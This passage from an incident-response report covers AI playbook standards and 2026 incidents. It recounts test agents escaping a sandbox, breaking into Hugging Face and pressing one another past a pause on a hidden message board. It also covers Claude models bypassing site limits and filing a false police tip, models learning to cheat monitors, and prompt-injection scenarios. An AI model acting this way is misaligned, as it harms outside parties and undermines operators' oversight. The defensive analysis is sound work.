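| Prevention | Stop an expected threat | Configure systems | Scan for vulnerabilities |
| Attack | Test defences by imitating an attacker | Set out the sequence of steps | Map the network |
| Engagement | Deceive or disrupt an attacker | Prepare, carry out and analyse the operation | (none) |

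These labels let a team search for playbooks by what they do. For example, a team can find every mitigation playbook that restricts access, whatever attack it was written for. But OASIS drew up the activities for ordinary computer networks. Returning a model to an earlier version fits under "revert a system", but preserving evidence has no activity of its own. Authors may add one, but a search will find it only if everyone uses the same name.

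### Checking training data for poison

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants misleading examples in the data from which a model learns. CoSAI's example is fake reviews that make a model favour certain products. The sample playbook for detecting this has four steps:

1. Start.
2. Run a prepared program that looks for shifts in the data and for odd labels.
3. Have a person review the anomaly scores, compare them with known patterns of poisoning, and confirm how likely poisoning is.
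4. End.

The file also sets the location of the training data and a threshold of 0.85, above which a data point counts as anomalous. Neither working step refers to these settings, so a team adopting the playbook has to connect them to the program.

The workflow then ends the same way whatever the reviewer concludes. It has no step for setting the suspect data aside or warning the people training the model. That is acceptable in a detection playbook if a mitigation playbook follows, but the library has none for training data.

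The sample also departs from the CACAO rules in small ways that would affect a search. It lists "identify indicators" among its activities, but no step does this, and OASIS requires a step for every listed activity. It also has an impact score of 60 out of 100, which in CACAO measures how much running the playbook might disrupt the organisation. OASIS suggests a score of about 1 for an investigation that makes no changes. The 60 probably refers to the impact of the attack. With that score, software that avoids disruptive playbooks would skip a harmless scan.

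### One playbook calling another

CACAO workflows can use eight kinds of step. Three are start, end and ordinary action steps, and four others run branches in parallel, test a condition, repeat a loop or choose among several cases. The eighth, the playbook action, runs another playbook, so a stored segment can be reused without being copied. OASIS compares this to the way programmers build software from shared modules.

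A playbook action gives the identifier of the playbook to run and can also specify a version, the information to pass in and the results to pass back. Suppose a company has one notification playbook for alerting the response team and opening a record. Every other playbook can call it, pass in the name of the affected system, and get back a record number. If the team's phone number changes, the company only has to update the notification playbook.

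Sharing a segment this way has two risks. If the calling step doesn't specify a version, the latest one runs, so an edit made for one incident type changes the response to every type that uses the segment. Specifying a version prevents this but also keeps later corrections from being applied. The second risk is that the called playbook uses the people and machines listed in its own file, so one from another company would refer to that company's staff until somebody changed it.

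Other features help with problems that came up in the older planning programs. Each step can have an owner, a time limit and a separate next step in case of failure, so if the engineer who can shut down a model doesn't answer within ten minutes, the workflow can go to a deputy. An organisation that modifies someone else's playbook must give it a new identifier and should record the original. This shows where the new playbook came from but not why it was changed. DIAL stored the reasons for changes, which proved very useful.

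CACAO's main omission is that it has no fields for preconditions or effects, which a program needs in order to spot conflicts between segments. An author can test a precondition with a conditional step and add fields through an extension, but another company's software may not support the added fields.

Another obstacle is that many playbooks are not in this format. Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy to Standard*, describe them as scattered through PDFs, internal wikis and emails. Their program has a language model convert a playbook piece by piece and try again when a syntax checker finds errors. It made far fewer errors than simpler prompting. However, a syntax check cannot show whether the original playbook was good, or whether two companies mean the same thing by "playbook". *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) cites a study of 1,217 playbooks that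 found ambiguity about how organisations define and adapt them.

### The five response samples

CoSAI's other five samples are responses to attacks:

- prompt injection through user input, web content or an agent's settings
- false records planted in an agent's memory
- false tags on the documents or products a system looks up
- hidden triggers planted in an agent's memory or documents
- stolen cloud credentials

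The first four correspond to attacks that researchers demonstrated in papers. The last corresponds to the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, and CoSAI's account of that breach mentions no AI system. None of the five records a past AI incident together with the response to it, so they resemble HICAP's standard procedures more than its recorded episodes.

All five playbooks follow nearly the same sequence: detect the attack, contain it, alert a team, usually clean up, and log the incident. Each has its own alert and log steps. None uses CACAO's feature for calling another playbook, which would have made the collection a library of segments.

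The five sample playbooks are useful as drafts for a person to read and adapt, but *Defending AI Systems* (2025), CoSAI's announcement of the framework, is optimistic in calling them "immediately usable". OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can run them. The samples also have the type "incident-response", which is not one of CACAO's eight playbook types, and branch with a "decision" step, which CACAO doesn't define. A search for mitigation playbooks would miss them, and strict software would probably reject them.

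The more serious weakness is that each workflow first checks for its own attack and ends if it finds none. A team with a misbehaving agent and a scanner that finds no injected prompt would reach the end of the prompt injection playbook without having contained anything. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, because their procedures helped only after a correct diagnosis.

The tag-poisoning sample also rebuilds the search index without copying the old one, although another part of the same CoSAI guide advises saving it first. A list of each step's effects would have exposed this conflict.

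### Japan's grid and Virginia's clock

In its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute asks two questions about each AI system: whether operators can observe what it is doing, and whether they can control it. Operators who can stop a system but can't see inside it tend to shut down too much, while those who can see inside it but can't stop it can only watch the incident continue. The book contains no playbooks, and the institute states that it is not a list of best practices.

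The grid serves as a quick check of preconditions for the segments in a library. Segments that trace the cause need observation, and segments that isolate a single component need control. If a system lacks either, the team knows before any incident which segments it can't use.

The institute illustrates this with three invented incidents. In one, a call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free because someone hid an instruction in the FAQ it consults. Nobody can find the cause, and management returns the project to a trial. In a second version of the story, better monitoring detects the edit and the assistant switches to a safe copy of the FAQ. The institute did not test whether monitoring would work this well. A more practical proposal is that developers register containment measures for each system while they build it, when somebody still knows what each measure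 requires and what it would break.

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) is for state agencies and reads more like an office procedure. Its strength is its deadlines. Within one hour, staff stop a system that is causing material harm, if possible, and preserve the evidence. Within four hours, a team contains the problem and, if it followed a model update, rolls back to an earlier, validated version. Most notifications are due in 24 to 48 hours. The investigation is due within five business days, corrections within ten, and the review within twenty.

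The template bases severity mostly on exposure of personal information. Exposing the data of 100 people is Level 1, the most serious, while an operational failure involving no personal information is Level 3. A chatbot that gave away a large sum of public money might rank below one that leaked ten addresses. An agency whose AI agent can spend money should add a line to the template for financial losses.

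The table sorts the three documents' samples and scenarios by the four causes of AI incidents.

| Cause | CoSAI's samples | Japan's scenarios | Virginia's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | All six | Planted instructions in a report and in a question list | Data breach at an AI vendor |
| Misuse | None | None | Staff paste a complaint into a public chatbot; an agency reuses data without notice |
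| Malfunction | None | Mislabelled training data | A fraud detector flags 50 legitimate applications |
| Uninstructed action | None | None | None |

Attacks on an AI system's data, memory and documents, and leaks of personal information, have the best coverage. None of the three has a playbook for scams and faked voices, the largest group in Atherton's recent list. CoSAI lists "rogue agentic AI" as an incident type but gives it one line, with the example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks.

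Specialists have written separately about the most extreme uninstructed actions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites 2025 plans from RAND and Apollo and describes Apollo's as the most thorough and specific so far. United States agencies added practices for control incidents in October 2026. An ordinary company whose agent oversteps its permissions has less guidance, so the worked example below covers that kind of failure.

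### What a segment record should hold

The table shows what the planning programs, the reactor procedures and the playbooks each contribute to a good record of a segment, and where each contribution would go in CACAO.

| Field | What it contains | Place in CACAO |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the segment achieves | Name, type and activities |
| Preconditions | What must be true before the first step | No field; a conditional step can test it |
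| Owner | The role responsible, and a deputy | Owner of each step |
| Steps | Actions in order, with a fallback for each | Workflow |
| Effects | What becomes true, and what the steps destroy or use up | No field |
| Way back | How to undo the segment, or a note that nobody can | No field; another playbook can do it |
| Warning signs | Observations that would show the segment does not apply | No field |
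| Origin | The incident or exercise it came from, and later changes | Creator and source playbook |

A step's owner may not be the person who approves it. In CoSAI's example of how to divide responsibilities, an AI engineer takes a model offline, but the incident commander is accountable for the decision. If the record names only the engineer, the team has to find out during the incident who can approve the step.

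Some segments can be much shorter if software runs them. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) gave AI agents stored rules with three parts: the tool whose use triggers a check, the condition to check for, and the remedy. After each incident, the agent also writes a rule to block similar plans in the future. On three kinds of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents and completed over 95% of the remedies.

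Such a rule could cancel the first improper refund within seconds. However, in AIR the agent itself judges whether something has gone wrong and carries out the remedy. This works when an otherwise sound agent makes a mistake, but after a bad model update the agent's judgement may be faulty, so a library also needs segments that people or separate software can carry out.

### A worked example: refunds nobody approved

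In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds, which an employee must approve. The morning after a model update, the finance department notices that the agent is paying about four refunds a minute without approval, averaging $30 each. The shop's library has four segments that might help.

| Segment | Preconditions | Owner | Steps | Effects | Way back |
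|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend payment rights | The agent is still paying refunds. Staff can switch off its payment permission separately. | Payments manager | Revoke the permission. Hold refunds in the queue. Confirm that a test refund fails. | The agent can't pay. Refund requests wait for staff. The agent keeps running. | Issue a new permission after a manager approves it. |
| Restore the earlier model | The trouble began after an update. The earlier version is available. | AI engineer | Load the earlier version. Restart the agent. Run test conversations. | The earlier model answers customers. The restart wipes the agent's working memory, including recent prompts not yet saved. | Reload the updated version, if someone kept a copy. |
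| Preserve prompts and logs | Logging is on. The agent has not restarted. Staff can export the records. | Security analyst | Copy prompts, answers, tool calls, memory and both model versions to read-only storage. Note who copied them and when. | Investigators have the evidence. A second copy of customers' data now needs protection. | Delete the copies when the law allows. |
| Notify customers | Unapproved refunds have stopped. Staff know which customers are affected. | Head of customer service | Agree the wording with the lawyers. Send it. Open a line for questions. | Customers know what happened. | None, except a correction. |

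HICAP's formula (matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of stored questions) can score these segments. Early on, the team has four answers: the agent is still paying refunds, the trouble began after an update, the earlier version is available, and logging is on. Later it learns that it can switch off the payment permission separately, that the agent has not restarted, and that it can export the records. It doesn't yet know which customers are affected.

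| Segment | Score with four answers | Score with all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier model | (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1 | (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Suspend payment rights | (1 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5 | (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Preserve prompts and logs | (1 − 0) ÷ 3 = 0.33 | (3 − 0) ÷ 3 = 1 |
| Notify customers | (0 − 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5 | (0 − 2) ÷ 2 = −1 |

With four answers, restoring the earlier model scores clearly highest, and it is also what most engineers would think of first. With all the answers, three segments tie. The formula was built to rank alternative ways of doing one task, but these are four different tasks, so a high score means that a segment fits the situation and doesn't show that it should be done first.

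If the team follows the early ranking, the restart wipes the working memory. The segment for preserving evidence then has one failed precondition but still scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33, the same as at the start, so the score doesn't reflect the loss of the recent prompts. Treating the preconditions as strict, as HICAP did for standard procedures, would at least mark the segment as unavailable.

The effects column determines the order. Evidence can be preserved only if the agent hasn't restarted, and restoring the model restarts it, so the evidence must be copied before the model is restored. Copying takes time, and the agent keeps paying refunds meanwhile. Suspending its payment rights stops the losses without a restart, so that step comes first. Suppose suspension takes 2 minutes, copying 25 and restoring 10.

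| Order | Minutes until unapproved refunds stop | Refunds paid meanwhile | Recent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore, then preserve | 10 | 40 ($1,200) | Lost |
| Preserve, then restore | 35 | 140 ($4,200) | Kept |
| Suspend, preserve, restore | 2 | 8 ($240) | Kept |

Notifying customers comes last, because it needs the list of those affected and nobody can take it back.

This order also reconciles two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. CoSAI recommends making copies before containment, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists revoking credentials and freezing queues before taking snapshots and preserving logs and memory. Resetting a memory destroys evidence but revoking a credential doesn't, so the team has to check what each containment step would destroy.

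The better order works only if the team can switch off the agent's payment permission without affecting the checkout. If they share it, switching it off would stop all sales. The team would then have to either stop the agent and lose the evidence, or let it pay out about another $3,000 while they copy the evidence. A shop might reasonably accept the extra payouts. If the agent were giving patients the wrong doses, the team should stop it at once, even though they would lose the evidence.

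### Indexing by what must be protected

The example assumed that the update caused the trouble, but someone could instead have hidden an instruction in the shop's FAQ, as in the Japanese scenario. Restoring the earlier model would then have no effect, and the refunds would continue in the first two orders.

A library indexed by incident type makes the team identify the type at the start. The team might look under prompt injection, data poisoning or faulty update, and in CoSAI's sample playbooks a negative scan would end the search. The reactor industry instead indexed its procedures by the function that operators must protect. The shop could do the same, listing the functions in order of priority.

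| Function | What to check | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Money leaves only with approval | Refunds in the payment system that have no approval | Suspend payment rights; ask the payment processor to hold refunds |
| Evidence survives | Whether a copy exists before any restart or reset | Preserve prompts and logs |
| Customers can get help | Waiting time for an answer | Move requests to staff; restore the earlier model |
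| Affected people know | Affected customers not yet told | Notify customers |

The first check fails whatever the cause, so the team suspends payments without a diagnosis. Once the earlier model is running, staff can repeat the check by restoring the agent's payment rights in a test account and seeing whether unapproved refunds reappear. If they do, the update was not the cause, or not the whole cause, and the rights stay suspended in the live system.

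Indexing by function also brings in segments from other fields. Asking the processor to hold refunds is an ordinary response to card fraud and would not normally be filed under AI incidents, but it gives the shop another option when the agent's permission can't be suspended separately. The shop's segment would also help a warehouse whose agent ships goods without orders. The function there is that goods leave only with an approved order, and the team would suspend shipping rights instead of payment rights.

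The checks must not depend on the agent, because a misbehaving agent may record its refunds as approved. The shop should instead compare the payment system with the approvals that staff entered. The shop also has to choose the functions in advance, without the decades of engineering behind the reactor list, and it may miss one. If the agent can no longer pay refunds but starts promising them to customers in writing, none of the four checks would detect this, because nobody listed "the agent makes only promises the shop will keep" as a function.

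The team still has to find the cause eventually, because cleaning a poisoned question list and retraining a faulty model are different jobs. The index by incident type is better for this, and CoSAI's samples become useful again. Farley's operators used both kinds of procedure together, and an AI library can attach both labels to each segment. CACAO already has a field for free-form labels, so an author would only need to add one line.

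## The AI incidents of 2026 and the United States guidance that followed

CoSAI's samples lack records of real responses, but two such records appeared in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by United States government agencies.

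The tables below sort the responders' steps into stored, adapted and new. A stored step is one that security teams ordinarily have a procedure for. An adapted step is a familiar procedure changed to suit an AI system, and a new step is one with no obvious existing procedure. The labels are judgements based on the published accounts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software.

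| Date | What responders did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. | No response recorded |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop. | Stored |
| 5–6 July | After a server that supplied software packages failed, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access. They took it offline, kept its storage, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw. | Stored |
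| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. | Stored |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, told law enforcement and published an account. | Stored |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face analysed the attacker's log with a language model on its own computers. | Adapted |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and blocked it from running again. | Adapted |
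| 20 July | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used as a message board and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. | Adapted |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, then told the public. | Stored |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of models involved, locked away their weights and stopped training models derived from the main one. | New |

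On 5 July the responders saw a compromised server and competently handled it as a break-in. But the intruders were the company's own test agents, and the tests resumed two days later. By 8 July agents were back on the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Weick's warning applies here, since the team had mistaken a new emergency for one it knew how to handle.

One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and other staff had identified it while investigating the June alert. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the July response. At Babcock & Wilcox, too, a warning had not reached the people who needed it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

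If OpenAI had indexed its procedures by function, less would have depended on passing that knowledge along. A sandbox, the isolated computer on which an agent runs its code, has to keep the agent within its permitted network access. If staff had checked this function the way Farley's operators check core cooling, its status in late May would have been red, and they would have stopped the affected runs until they had restored it, whatever the agents were trying to do.

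OpenAI has since written a rule for the kind of decision its staff faced on 27 June. Its most severe alerts now reach someone at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Farley's trees had no such rule for uncertain cases. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and other agents may behave differently.

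### Evidence, notification and restarting

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. An easily overlooked precondition of a plan segment for analysing an attack with AI is therefore that the team already has a capable model it can run itself.

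The log was also incomplete. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover from the agents' logs on an outside service. They matched these actions against the platform's own records.

OpenAI learned of the break-in as a customer, and on 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. The two investigations were connected by comparing a few credentials and addresses, so a notification segment should include such details as well as a description of the harm.

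Shutting down the models was the least familiar task. OpenAI reported that the whole family was shut down by 23 July, but staff found another, little-used version running and stopped it on 29 July. To withdraw a model, a team needs a list of every saved version and every model trained from it, which would be hard to compile during an incident.

OpenAI allows work to resume one workload at a time, with monitoring, review and restricted network access. It did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cybersecurity tests. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the agents' behaviour. Their assessment resembles an independent accident inquiry, except that the investigators can read much of the agents' reasoning.

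### The false tip and Anthropic's other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), transcripts of past tests showed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A wider search then found the cases Anthropic reported in October.

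| Date | What responders did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic searched old test transcripts and reported the three break-ins on 30 July. | Adapted |
| After the July findings | It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. | Adapted |
| 28 September | It found a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police, ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for later tests. | Stored |
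| 7–8 October | It told the police and met them the next day. | Stored |
| By 9 October | It notified the other agencies, briefed the White House and published its report. | Stored |
| October | It suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations. | Adapted |
| October | It ran its new blocking tools against the reported cases. | Adapted |
| October | It began removing or repairing training tasks that rewarded models for getting round restrictions. | New |

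Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) is the source for the pause in July and August. It reports that the company also paused some training.

The police tip shows why searching old transcripts matters. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model filled in a form about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or entering personal data but did not mention submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

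The tip went to spam, and investigators never received it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Nine days is long for a short message to one police department, but most of the 81-day delay was in detection. A better notification segment could shorten only the nine days.

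The suspension of internet access was a broad response to a mixed set of cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a flaw on a university's server and reached data that normally costs money. Cutting the connection doesn't require explaining each case first, so it works as a containment plan for a problem that is not yet understood. It also prevents Anthropic from testing models on live websites, where many of them will eventually work.

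Anthropic intends to keep the restriction until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the new tools blocked every reported case. This is a reasonable minimum for tools built after those incidents. OpenAI's repairs in early July had also closed the route its staff knew about.

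### Ten practices in five phases

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document's title uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use it for AI in official communications. The table is based on the National Law Review's summary.

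| Phase | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation. | Give agents only the access they need. Build ways to stop them quickly. Begin a run only when senior leaders accept the risk. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Define what each agent may do. Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits. Keep agents away from the logs. |
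| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the activity. | Preserve weights, logs and blocked actions. Pause similar agents. Revoke credentials. |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Rebuild from verified copies. Replay the incident against the new controls. Record the remaining risk. |
| Report | 8. Tell affected parties. 9. Tell the government. 10. Tell the public. | Share timelines and transcripts with the affected organisation's responders. |

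Most of this is stored knowledge. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on NIST's general incident response guide, SP 800-61, and its Cybersecurity Framework. But Practice 7 includes "training-safe recovery", which has no counterpart in ordinary incident response. If staff penalise a model every time a monitor catches it cheating during training, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The agencies therefore advise developers to recover without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect.

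The July incident is a useful check on the practices, although the agencies already knew of such incidents when they wrote them. Pausing similar agents under practice 6 would probably have prevented the break-in if staff had done it on 27 June or 5 July. Replaying the incident under practice 7 would have helped less. OpenAI had blocked the route the agents used in June, so a replay would have passed, but the agents found another route.

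A better safeguard is practice 1's assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Teams that assume this would attack their own controls before a restart instead of only repeating the last attack. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the agencies' advice to use both people and AI systems for these attacks, but to use AI systems only where they could not harm critical systems by straying outside their task.

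Practice 6 also covers removing anything an agent has left behind to regain access. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, even though the known credentials had been revoked.

### Control incidents and near-misses

In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's explicit or implicit limits. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system. Hacking can qualify, as can unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders.

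The break-in at Hugging Face clearly fits. The police tip is harder to classify, because the model was not told to contact the police but was not forbidden to submit forms. Inventing a witness statement arguably broke an implicit limit, though an unread tip could be considered too insignificant to count. Recording it as a near-miss would be sensible, since a library can store the same lesson under either label.

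Near-misses are also worth collecting because full incidents are rare. One laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust.

The definition excludes prompt injection and planted backdoors because an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. This separates attacks on an agent from cases where the agent departs from its task on its own, which may need a change in training.

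The BeyondTrust article objects that responders often do not know an agent's intent during an incident. They have only an account, its permissions and a record of its actions. This is a good reason not to require the label before acting. Staff can revoke credentials and save the logs first, then decide whether somebody planted an instruction.

The July incident also included a case that the definition does not settle. OpenAI quotes an agent that recognised an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. This second agent was neither the operator nor an adversary in the ordinary sense. If its message counted as an instruction, a group of agents could fall outside the definition by instructing one another, so the group's behaviour as a whole should probably count as uninstructed.

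### NIST's planned update

NIST's planned revision of SP 800-61 may have two parts, according to its Internal Report 8621 on the May workshop. MeriTalk reports that Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The split reflects the fact that a technically secure system can still cause harm.

The two parts would have to refer to each other, because one event can belong to both. For OpenAI the July incident was an unintended action by its own agents, and for Hugging Face it was an intrusion. A case library should store it as two linked entries, each with the steps one company took.

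NIST also plans to look at its guidance on keeping logs, and to set up a community where organisations can share lessons. It has set no deadlines. Earlier versions of the guide came out in 2004, 2012 and 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*), so a team that waits for the next one may wait a long time.

### Reporting duties fixed by law

Most segments in a library are suggestions that responders can change. A reporting duty is a segment whose trigger, recipient and deadline come from a law, so responders can only decide how to carry it out.

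| Rule | Who reports, and what | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents to national authorities. | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
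| United States Senate bill | Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon would report security incidents. | 72 hours | Proposed |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for these systems until no later than December 2027 for uses like hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2025, a separate rule, Article 55, has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

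Article 73 also affects the order of other segments, because a provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. In the refund example, if the system were high-risk, restoring the earlier model might have to wait for that notice. Suspending the agent's payment rights before the notice would be easier to defend, because it leaves the model unchanged. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so the notice need not take long.

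Neither the European article nor the Californian law would clearly have covered the two incidents. Article 73 does not apply to an internal research model that nobody has put on the market. Most of California's triggers require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Another trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether July's events met that description.

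These duties are also owed to a government, but the organisation that most needed to know in July was Hugging Face. The White House came closer to addressing this problem on 9 October, when officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

A stricter rule would require companies to notify everyone affected within 24 hours. OpenAI would have met it if the clock started with the alert on 19 July. Anthropic would have missed it by eight days over the police tip, though the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. The effect would depend heavily on what starts the clock. If it started when any employee saw an agent get past its network limits, OpenAI's deadline would have fallen in late May, before there was any break-in at Hugging Face to report. Such an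 early deadline would be useful only if companies also had to report near-misses.

In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises against deadlines that leave no room for thorough analysis. It also warns that a reporting mandate is no substitute for the ability to respond. That warning is fair, since OpenAI's main trouble in June was a decision to let the test continue. The argument for allowing time to analyze is weaker for notices to affected parties, since Hugging Face could have replaced its credentials without knowing why the agents were seeking them.

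### Objections to voluntary practices

Companies can ignore the October practices, which is the most obvious objection to them. But according to the National Law Review, the practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. That could give the practices real force, though mostly after something has gone wrong.

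The prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from sharing incident records, as McGregor noted of accident records. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the July incident, though OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which can keep the findings confidential. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assisted its lawyers. OpenAI still published a long report, but a smaller company might publish nothing, which would leave its incident out of a case library.

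Another complaint is about who the practices are for. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga counts about 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised agent actions at four AI companies between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The agencies say that the practices may apply to organisations that deploy agents, and under practice 8, developers should notify victims. But victims also need their own plan segments, such as one for finding out what an unfamiliar agent did in their systems.

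Late notification makes that harder. The executive points out that companies typically keep such logs for 90 days, while Philadelphia heard about the tip after 81 days and Australia heard from OpenAI about another case after 84. A victim in that position has about a week left to save its evidence. Keeping logs for longer would help, but it would reduce privacy somewhat if the logs contain personal information.

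The two security companies emphasize different aspects of how the practices handle accounts and credentials. The Mitiga executive notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its software, the machine and the network, but leaves out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses. The BeyondTrust article calls the treatment of digital identity the strongest part of the guidance. Both firms sell products in this area. Their views are compatible, because the agencies recommend limiting and revoking credentials but say less about monitoring how agents use them.

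The gap matters most when the credential belongs to someone else. Practice 6 calls for a developer to revoke the credentials it controls. In July, OpenAI could cut off its agents' internal accounts, but only Hugging Face could cancel the Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected. The owner field in a stored segment for revoking access therefore needs an outside contact for every service an agent can reach, including services nobody intended it to use.

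## Testing playbooks: exercises, simulations and withheld incidents

A rehearsal is an easy way to discover that a playbook lacks an outside contact or names someone who has left the company. Most published rehearsals for AI incidents have been tabletop exercises, in which responders talk through a simulated incident. These show whether people know who decides and whom to call, but not whether the steps work, because nobody carries them out. Testing the steps requires drills on real systems. Tabletop exercises also don't measure whether a library of plan segments helps with an incident it doesn't contain, which requires tests on withheld incidents.

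### CISA's two exercises and the playbook

In June 2024 CISA led the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry for joint planning. The participants worked through a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how their organisations would share information.

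Fifteen companies took part in the exercise, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the JCDC, said that part of the aim was to agree on vocabulary with companies new to the field. CISA had not yet finished a playbook, so it mostly used the session to gather material for one.

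The second exercise tested a draft playbook. The participants came from AI companies and from critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists attended the two exercises in total, so the second was probably larger.

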